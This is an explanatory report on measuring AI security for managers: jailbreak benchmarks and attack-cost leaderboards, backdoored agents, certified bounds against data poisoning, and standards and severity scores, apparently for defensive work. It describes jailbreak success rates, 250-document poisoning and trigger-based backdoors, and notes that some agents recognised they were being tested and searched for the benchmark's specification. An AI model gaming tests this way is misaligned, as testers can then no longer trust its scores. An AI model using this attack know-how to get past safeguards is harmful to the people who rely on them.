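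Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that a "successful" attack on an agent can mean anything from getting it to write a forbidden sentence to changing another computer system. They recommend reporting separately whether an attack changed the model's answer, the agent's plans or actions, or something outside the agent. In the hospital, the model might write down the wrong dose, the agent might decide to order it, and the pharmacy might receive the order. A test that checks only the model's answer gives little evidence of how often the pharmacy would receive such an order.

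### Thirty-two tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 7.9% and k at 32, this comes to about 93%.

Hu and colleagues reported a headline attack success rate of 92.7% for their backdoored agents, counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries succeeded. They considered this appropriate because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If the tries were independent, 92.7% would imply a success rate of about 7.9% per try, but the measured rate was 50.9%. The table shows the same comparison for all three of their models, using the file-path trigger.

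| Model size | Success per try | Over 32 tries, if independent | Over 32 tries, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.7% | 20% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | over 99.9% | 92.7% |

The measured figures are lower because some prompts are much easier to exploit than others. In an extreme case, a model might run the command every time on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Its success rate would be 50% per try and still 50% after 32 tries. Whenever prompts differ in this way, the formula gives too high a figure if it uses the average rate for p. Each row of the table also averages three separately trained models, which accounts for some of the difference but can't account for all of it. In the middle row, one of the three models succeeded on 25.7% of tries. If the tries were independent, it would have succeeded on practically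 every prompt, but none of the three exceeded 83.5%.

Real attackers also depart from the formula by learning from failures and changing their approach, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. On the other hand, repeated failures may alert the defender, who can block the account. A tester therefore can't work out the effect of 32 real attempts from the result of one, so a useful report gives the rate per attempt, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker could adapt between them.

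### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A benchmark fixes these choices in advance so that everyone tests systems in the same way. One of the most carefully documented benchmarks comes from MLCommons, a group of companies and universities that develops shared tests for AI. It measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results, published in October.

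The testers start with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They put each request to a model plainly, then disguise the same requests using known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge made up of several language models scores every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. For most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

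$$\text{RG} = \text{share of safe answers without attack} - \text{share of safe answers under attack}$$

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models. The average share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and template techniques produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and small wording changes did so 12% to 15% of the time. The largest increase was for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%.

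The comparison with plain requests is useful because a success rate alone does not show how much of the harm the attack caused. But the difference between the two rates can also mislead. Suppose one model's unsafe answers rise from 1% to 11% under attack, and another's rise from 30% to 35%. The second model's increase is half as large, but the model is over three times as likely to give an unsafe answer under attack. A buyer therefore needs both percentages for each model.

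Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning that they gave *fewer* unsafe answers under attack. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues could not tell which. They also point out that developers can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless, which would give the model a good score but annoy its users.

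The small number of requests limits the precision of the results. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests about violent crime, so the 1.56% represents three unsafe answers out of 192. For a single model with an average rate of unsafe answers, 264 plain requests leave a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way. The gap of 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, may therefore be little more than chance. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate of 0.1% or lower. On 264 plain requests, a model can only meet this by giving no unsafe answers, and a model with a true rate of 1% would have about a 7% chance of doing so.

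The judge is a more serious problem. To check it, the team used 859 answers that people had labelled. It passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If a share r of a model's answers were really unsafe, a judge with these error rates would report a share of

$$0.836\,r + 0.379\,(1-r)$$

Even a perfectly safe model would therefore appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, about twice the 18.65% that the benchmark reported under attack. The judge must have wrongly flagged safe answers far less often in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because more of the benchmark's answers were plain refusals, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published scores. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for comparing models. That is reasonable only if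 the judge makes similar errors on every model, and they acknowledge that it may not.

The labels are also uncertain. Nine people agreed well on which answers were unsafe in a first batch of 40, but a single reviewer labelled the other 819.

Comparisons with earlier versions are also unreliable. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that in the first version, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 points under attack. The team then changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, so the later figure of 7.57 is not reliable evidence of improvement. Among the three smaller models in the new version, the average gap was still about 21 points.

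None of these figures measures the danger from hacked training data. The benchmark explicitly excludes data poisoning, agents and attacks spread over several messages.

### A security company's leaderboard

Security companies have begun to publish their own rankings. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) analyses attacks on 15 models, and Cisco's LLM Security leaderboard covers more models and changes as new ones appear. Cisco recommends that developers publish a separate attack success rate for each type of attack whenever they release a model. This is good advice because the MLCommons average of 18.65% hides a range from 12% to 35.7%.

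Cisco also criticises widely used benchmarks, including the MLCommons family, for testing one message at a time and so understating the danger from persistent attackers. The criticism is fair, and MLCommons acknowledges this limit. But Cisco hosts its leaderboard on the website of AI Defense, a product it sells to protect AI systems, and it benefits commercially if models look unsafe without such protection. F5 Labs, which also scores leading models, belongs to a security vendor too. Both companies' figures may still be accurate, but their commercial interest gives buyers reason to ask how they chose the attacks, who judged the answers, and whether anyone without a product to sell has repeated the tests.

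### What the tests leave out

Iyer and colleagues examined whether public benchmarks, taken together, cover the attacks that researchers have published. They collected 932 papers and sorted the attacks into a grid of 24 cells, which pairs four attacker goals with six ways of getting past a defence. Three major benchmarks covered at most six cells, a quarter of the grid, or four if partial coverage is excluded. Three further benchmarks covered no additional cells. No benchmark covered attacks that aim to disrupt a service, although one published attack of this kind made a model produce 46 times as much text as usual.

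The covered quarter of the cells contains about 80% of the attack types on the team's list, because benchmark designers and other researchers have concentrated on the same popular attacks. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since an attack's popularity among researchers does not show how dangerous it is. That is a fair argument, but the count depends on how they drew the grid, and their own list contains no attack types for one of the six covered cells. The audit also leaves out attacks on training, although the team's software had found 414 types of them in the same papers, so it would not show whether any benchmark tests for poisoned data.

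Adding test cases to a benchmark does not necessarily improve it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared benchmarks for prompt injection and found that a large benchmark may repeat a narrow set of attacks thousands of times. Together, the benchmarks covered most individual features of an attack but left many combinations untested.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including many that do not involve an attacker. It found that 81% tested only known risks, usually with fixed prompts, and that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About a third stated which risks they did not cover.

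A pass-or-fail rate gives a rude remark the same weight as information about a fatal dose. It also doesn't account for how often each kind of request occurs, so Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by that frequency. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, so the expected number of failures is about six times as high for them. This adjustment makes sense for ordinary users but not for attackers, who can choose the category where the model is weakest, however rarely anyone else asks about it.

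Tests of defences are even rarer. Baek and colleagues examined in detail 22 studies that covered attacks on agents and had released code, data or other materials. Only seven tested a defence, and 16 tested single agents rather than groups. The researchers caution that these counts describe the studies they selected, not the whole field. Fixed tests overstate how well a defence will hold up against attackers who adapt to it. The researchers call for tests in which the attacker knows about the defence and has a stated budget for getting around it.

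Benchmarks also go out of date. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, a paper from a workshop at Dagstuhl in Germany, that researchers used some intrusion-detection data from the early 1990s for over a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. They would prefer a benchmark to work like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as the world does. Some tasks would have to stay the same so that people could compare scores from one year to the next.

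Abdelnabi and colleagues mostly discuss agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software. These agents may find it easier to break into the test than to solve it. In a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts online, some agents realised they were taking a test and searched for its specification. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend hiding random strings where an honest agent would have no reason to look. If a string turns up in an agent's work, the testers know not to trust the score.

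Abdelnabi and colleagues also object to reporting only an average, and recommend including the worst result and the spread. Two agents might each leak a patient's record in 5% of cases on average, but one leaks at about that rate in every test run, while the other leaks nothing in nine runs and half of the records in the tenth. A hospital choosing between them would want to know this, and couldn't learn it from the average alone.

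Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on the answers, but it makes the test harder to check. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking is Broken* that audits of some public question-answering benchmarks found that over 45% of the material overlapped with other sources that models may have learned from. They also warn that a private test leaves the public dependent on its owner. They propose, and are building, a shared system of secret questions that become public after use. MLCommons withholds its attacks from the public but lets authorised reviewers examine them.

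### Measuring what an attack costs

Testers can also measure how much money or expert time an attacker needs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the expected cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

If each attempt costs an attacker five cents, a developer who cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% raises the expected cost of a successful attack from 50 cents to $5. Almost anyone could still afford the attack, despite the much lower success rate.

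The most direct comparison of this kind is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. The group broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as working on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. It calculated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find one for each model.

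FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work in every field tested. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok that worked for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

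These figures are easier to use than success rates because they account for repeated attempts and a manager can compare them with what an attacker stands to gain. The difference between $58 and $14,000 is also too large to dismiss as noise. However, $58 is the price of an attack that FAR.AI found, while $14,000 reflects how much searching it did without finding one.

The prices also assume an attacker who has the toolkit and makes little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and it deliberately left some attacks out of the test. The models might also rank differently if tested with a different toolkit. FAR.AI says that a good result does not certify a model as secure.

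Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest also using a budget to check the benchmarks themselves. Testers could tell an agent to cheat on a benchmark, and treat the benchmark as secure for practical purposes if the agent has failed after spending, say, $10,000. They call this a coarse measure, not a guarantee. The right budget depends on what is at stake, since $10,000 would deter a bored student but not a criminal who expected to make $1 million from the hospital's records.

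Nobody has published comparable prices for poisoning attacks, and they would be harder to estimate. A jailbreaker can try again within seconds, whereas someone who plants false records has to wait for the developer to train a model on them, and may get only one chance. The outcome can also vary widely between training runs, as it did for the middle-sized model that Hu and colleagues trained. Testers would therefore have to repeat the whole training many times to estimate the cost of a successful attack. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model might be able to afford this, but even a second run would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

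## Can any method guarantee a limit on what an attacker can achieve?

Some methods can, but only against an attacker who stays within a stated limit, such as changing no more than 160 training records. The guarantee, called a certified bound, is a mathematical proof that covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. An attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

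If the hospital tests its model against 20 known poisoning attacks and none succeeds, a different attack still might. A proof that changing up to 160 records cannot alter a patient's diagnosis covers every way an attacker could choose those records. The hospital still needs some reason to believe that the attacker could not have changed more than 160.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The best-known method is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). The developer splits the training records into many parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every new case. A hash function assigns each record to a part. The function can be very simple (for images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values), but its result must depend only on the record itself, so that inserting or deleting one record doesn't move any others to different parts. Each insertion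 or deletion then affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a patient, with 620 votes for pneumonia, 300 for viral infection and 80 for other diagnoses. The most one record can do is turn a vote for pneumonia into a vote for viral infection, which narrows the gap of 320 by two. After 160 such changes, the vote is tied at 460 each. In general, the prediction survives

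$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leading label and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here that gives 160 changes, or 159 if a tie would go against pneumonia. To survive 250 changes, the model would need a gap of about 500, for example 720 votes to 220.

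Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. A bound of 160 therefore covers 160 added records but only 80 altered ones. The proof also requires that training on the same records always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the records and fixed the random numbers used in training.

Unlike many filters, this method needs no trusted sample. If an attacker has added 100 false records to the hospital's data, that data differs from the clean data by 100 changes. Any prediction with a bound of 160 would therefore have been the same with the clean data, even if nobody has found the false records. The prediction may still be wrong, because genuine records can also lead a model to a wrong prediction.

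The guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The hospital can count the votes on a patient's notes exactly as typed, including any odd phrase, and calculate the bound for that patient.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

The vote is closer for some patients than for others, so the bounds differ, and researchers summarise them over a test set. Certified accuracy at r changes is the share of test cases that the model gets right and whose predictions provably survive r changes. If a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and 600 of those predictions have a bound of at least 250, its certified accuracy at 250 is 60%. This figure is cautious because it allows for an attacker who chooses a different set of 250 changes for each patient,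 while a real attacker has to use the same set against everyone.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
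| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

A vote among k models can never guarantee its answer against more than k/2 changes to the training data, so a large bound requires splitting the data into many parts, which leaves fewer records for each model. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model learned from about 50 photographs and was right only 23% of the time. The method works much better on digits because they are easier to learn from a few examples. Training took little computation in both cases. The 1,200 models for digits took about six and a half hours in total on one graphics processor.

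Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that if a task takes at least n clean records to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a set of N. The intuition is that above that number, a random sample of n records would probably include a poisoned one. If the hospital has 100,000 records and a diagnosis takes 1,000 to learn, the limit would be within a constant factor of 100. Wang and colleagues proved this for several simplified problems and left the general claim as a conjecture.

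If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from fewer records. Training on varied copies of each image doubled the bounds on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned records a defence can tolerate could also grow with the data set. This does not seem to hold for ordinary training, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed at every size they tested.

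### Larger bounds for weaker attackers

Researchers can prove stronger guarantees if they assume a more limited attacker. If the attacker can change only the labels, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split up. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, this version of Levine and Feizi's method was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and had a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels.

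Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, reduced the number of models needed by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand. The original proof assumes that a single changed label can flip a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, a tie would go to the leader, and flipping each model's vote takes 40 changed labels. The original proof guarantees that the prediction survives only three changed labels. But the attacker has to flip four models, which takes 160 changed labels, so the prediction survives 159.

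On CIFAR-10, ten models of one kind withstood a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind. Both numbers are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different kind of model, so the main advantage is needing fewer models. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate more closely as they get wider.

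Changed labels are also the easiest tampering for people to catch. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found 92% of the images whose only fault was a wrong label but under 14% of the altered images with correct labels, which these larger bounds do not cover.

### Bounds for language models

Language models are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. If poisoned records change the first token of an answer, a guarantee about the second no longer applies. Most changes of wording are also harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore defines two guarantees. Stability means the attacker cannot change any token in a stretch of text. Validity means the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as a tenfold dose.

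Their largest test was on an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. That is almost the maximum for 500 models, so the models' votes must have been nearly unanimous in about half of the cases.

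The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, because all 500 models had to run one after another. Running them side by side would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answers up to six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median bound fell to 163.

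The results were much weaker for training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker split that data into only 20 parts, so no bound for a single answer could exceed ten changed examples. With nine changed examples, standard voting guaranteed the first token of an answer for between 10% and 46% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, the guarantee covered half a token or less. A better way of counting votes raised the share of prompts to between 42% and 62%, but the guarantee still covered only about one token on average.

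Validity was easier to guarantee. The researchers calculated how many of 100 prompts the same nine examples could affect at once, and found that at least 92% were safe from an attempt to force the first token of a harmful answer. The defence also did better in practice than its bounds guarantee. In tests of a known attack that poisoned 10% of the data, far more than the guarantees cover, it cut the highest success rate from 49% to under 6%.

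These bounds apply only to fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-choosing models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could have swayed every vote. Splitting the pretraining data as well would severely limit the size of each model. If Souly and colleagues' largest training set were divided into 500 parts, each model would get 520 million tokens, enough by the usual rule of thumb for 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

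### Limiting the influence of every record

Differential privacy offers a different guarantee and involves no splitting or voting. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing personal data. It limits how much any one record can affect the result. In the usual method, the developer caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. The noise makes the finished model partly random, and changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means a stricter limit.

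Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that this also limits poisoning. An attacker who changes k records can be thought of as changing one record k times over, and the factors multiply:

$$\Pr[\text{outcome} \mid \text{poisoned data}] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome} \mid \text{clean data}]$$

Suppose ε is 1, and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that misses a certain patient's pneumonia. Changing three records can multiply that chance by at most e³, or about 20, raising it to no more than 2%. Changing six can raise it to no more than 40%. With seven, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. With 250, the factor has 109 digits. To limit the factor to 20 for 250 changed records, ε would have to be about 0.012.

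Practical methods usually also allow a small extra probability, δ, which weakens the guarantee further. However, when Ma and colleagues attacked two simple types of model, the attacks achieved less than the formula allows, so a useless bound does not prove that an attack will work.

Current language models are far from an ε of 0.012. Google's developers pretrained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch with an ε of at most 2, using 2,048 chips. It answered 11% of trivia benchmark questions correctly, compared with 40% for a similar Google model trained without differential privacy. The developers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

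The limit applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each document. A poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens, so it would span at least two sequences. Two sequences alone allow a factor of e⁴, or about 55. VaultGemma's training also repeated some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts separately.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also make a model less accurate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that with an ε of 3, a small Llama model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79.5% to 46.2%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

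The method also limits the influence of honest records, because it does not distinguish them from false ones. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a fact had to recur several times in the training data before a model trained this way learned it. The models also stated more falsehoods, rather than only omitting what they had not learned. A hospital's model could therefore give worse answers about rare diseases, which few of the hospital's records mention.

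### Bounds for altered inputs

Randomised smoothing gives a matching guarantee for evasion attacks, which alter only the input. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no sufficiently small alteration can change it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The permitted alteration was so small that changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range would use all of it.

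A backdoor attack can alter both the training data and the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the two guarantees into one that covers a limited number of changed training records and a small change to the input. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one version requires training many models to estimate the probabilities. The paper also corrects an earlier published bound that did not fully account for the combined effect of several poisoned records.

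### What a manager can do with a bound

With a bound, the hospital can ask how much access an attacker has instead of how skilled the attacker is. If it accepts no more than 40 records a month from any clinic, a dishonest clinic would need more than four months to exceed a bound of 160 records. This estimate would apply to any false records the clinic could send, whereas the hospital's earlier estimate of six months applied only to one backdoor it had tested.

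The hospital could also split its data by clinic. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to linked records and explains that the proof needs only a limit on how many parts one tampered item can affect. By the same reasoning, if each clinic's records all go into one part, a dishonest clinic controls only one vote, however many false records it sends. With 20 clinics, the result of a 15 to 5 vote would stay the same with at least four dishonest clinics. But each model would learn from only one clinic's patients, and the hospital would have to prevent anyone from posing as several clinics.

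When a supplier offers a bound, the manager should ask for the certified accuracy at a stated number of changes, the accuracy without an attack, what counts as a change, and which stage of training the bound covers. Two suppliers' figures are comparable only if they use the same number of changes, definition of a change, stage of training and test cases. The voting method also gives a bound for each patient, so the hospital could send cases with close votes to a doctor. A close vote is not evidence of tampering, because the patient may just be unusual.

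The hospital cannot use a bound to find out how many records an attacker has actually changed. It can estimate a maximum for its own files from its access controls and its records of where the data came from. There is no comparable maximum for text from the public web, because anyone can keep posting.

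## What do standards, severity scores and surveys tell a manager?

To use a certified bound, the hospital has to know that its rules really limit how many records a clinic can send. Security specialists call such rules controls. Standards list the controls an organisation should have, and an auditor can check whether it has them. Managers also come across severity scores, maturity models and surveys, which measure different things.

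| Instrument | What it observes | A good result for the hospital | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whether controls exist | Staff verify the signature on every batch of records | A clinic signs false diagnoses |
| Severity score | How serious one known flaw is | All the known flaws are minor | Nobody has found the worst flaw |
| Maturity model | What a security team does | The team does most of what leading companies do | Those practices may not stop poisoning |
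| Survey | What organisations report about themselves | Few hospitals report poisoned data | The victims may not have noticed |

### NIST's guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) explains that the actions under these functions are not a checklist. Organisations can adopt as much or as little of the accompanying advice as they like.

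The framework supports what the MIT Sloan interviewees said about measurement. One of its chapters, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), acknowledges a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. It warns that people can oversimplify measurements or game them. Data from outside suppliers makes risk harder to measure, because the supplier and the customer may measure it in different ways, and the supplier may not disclose its method. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

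Under NIST's *Measure*, organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks first, and document any risks that they will not or cannot measure. The hospital could follow this part of the framework by recording that it has no way to measure its exposure to poisoned records. An honest entry would be better than an invented score and useful to anyone buying the system, but it would not reduce the exposure.

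NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes would not give managers a better way to measure security.

The taxonomy of attacks is also changing. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and on ways to limit the damage. The March 2025 edition remains the latest final version. A shared vocabulary helps a hospital and its supplier agree on which attacks their contract covers, but it doesn't help them estimate how likely those attacks are.

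The new draft refers to "SI systems". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed NIST to use the term "super intelligence", so recent NIST documents use "SI" where older ones used "AI".

A third project is closer to something an auditor could use. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from it adapted to a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) outlined its first AI overlay, for models that make predictions. One of its two examples is a model that screens job applicants. Members of the public supply the input, and the organisation updates the model after each round of hiring. NIST planned to release the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish all five volumes in 2027, if it had the resources.

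NIST's proposed controls for this overlay include integrity checks, provenance, proof that components are authentic, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. An auditor could check whether the hospital has each of them, but the outside clinic's false diagnoses could still pass the integrity, provenance and authenticity checks.

One control in the outline is "quality metrics". In NIST's catalogue, this means that developers define their metrics at the start of a project and later provide evidence that they met them. Because developers choose the measure, a supplier could pick accuracy on held-out patients, which a backdoor with a rare trigger would hardly affect.

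NIST has not settled on its own measure of AI security. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that the agency asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. In autumn 2026, NIST was collecting comments on TEVV-Athlon, a general framework for evaluating AI systems. That June, NIST (2026) had announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to support a move towards continuous monitoring and updating.

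Industry regulators are writing their own lists. The OCC, the US agency that supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that covers data governance, outside suppliers, cybersecurity and testing, among other things (OCC, 2026). Much of this material overlaps, so a supplier that claims to follow ten frameworks may be counting the same few controls ten times. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published a guide to this material in September 2026. The guide, *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

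### European and international standards

ETSI, a European standards body, adapted a British government code of practice into a European standard for AI security, EN 304 223, around the start of 2026. The standard requires developers who use public data to record where and when they obtained it, including the web address, because its drafters expected developers to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. If somebody later reports that a web page contained poisoned text, the developer can check whether its training data includes that page.

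The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a broader standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how an organisation manages AI. It includes controls on the quality and provenance of data, and organisations can pay an independent auditor to certify that they meet it. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, and the auditor does not search the training data for tampered records. In 2025, ISO also circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance specifically on security threats to AI systems but sets no pass mark.

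The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the system's purpose. It also requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning "where appropriate". Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, along with the metrics they used, but they do not have to state any such figure for security.

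The Act's drafters were aware of the gap, and Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. No provider has yet had to comply with Article 15, so there are no rulings on what "appropriate" means for poisoned data.

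European hospitals already have a related duty under the General Data Protection Regulation to protect personal data in proportion to the risk. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* uses "integrity" in the wider sense, which also requires information to be reliable for its intended use, so hashes alone would not establish integrity.

### How a severity score works

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually rate it from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 4.0, an assessor answers 11 questions to get the base score. Five are about how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether they need an account. The other six are about damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any other systems the attack affects.

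The designers of version 4.0 sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and based the scores on those comparisons. A score of 8 therefore reflects expert opinion about severity. It does not mean that an attack is twice as likely or would cost twice as much as with a score of 4.

Suppose a dishonest clinic sends the hospital 250 false records that share a trigger. The clinic can do this over the network with an ordinary account, without special conditions or help from anyone inside. The records reveal no secrets and interrupt no service. Leaving aside any effect on other systems, the severity score then depends only on how much the assessor thinks the records damage integrity. The score is 7.1 (High) if the assessor judges the damage to be serious, 5.3 (Medium) if limited, and 0 if there is none.

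Assessors could defend all three answers. CVSS defines integrity as the trustworthiness and truth of information, which suggests that false diagnoses damage it. But CVSS attributes the damage to unauthorised changes, and the hospital had authorised the clinic to send records, so an assessor might find no damage. Another might call the damage limited, because 250 records are a tiny part of the hospital's data, or serious, because a patient could die.

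CVSS suits poisoned data poorly in other ways too. A CVSS score normally describes a flaw in a particular version of a product, which users can fix by installing a newer one. To remove poisoned data, the hospital may have to find the false records and train its model again. The assessor also has to know what the flaw lets an attacker do, but a hospital that has found an odd phrase in 50 records may not know whether it affects the model. The same file is also harmless in a hospital that never trains a model on it.

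### Scoring the clinic's false records

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for what an AI agent can do with a flaw. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. Spektion, a security company, reported that version 0.8 was still current in the middle of the year.

The assessor starts with the CVSS base score, B, then rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and F is their sum. The final score is

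$$S = \Big(B + (10 - B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\Big)\cdot M$$

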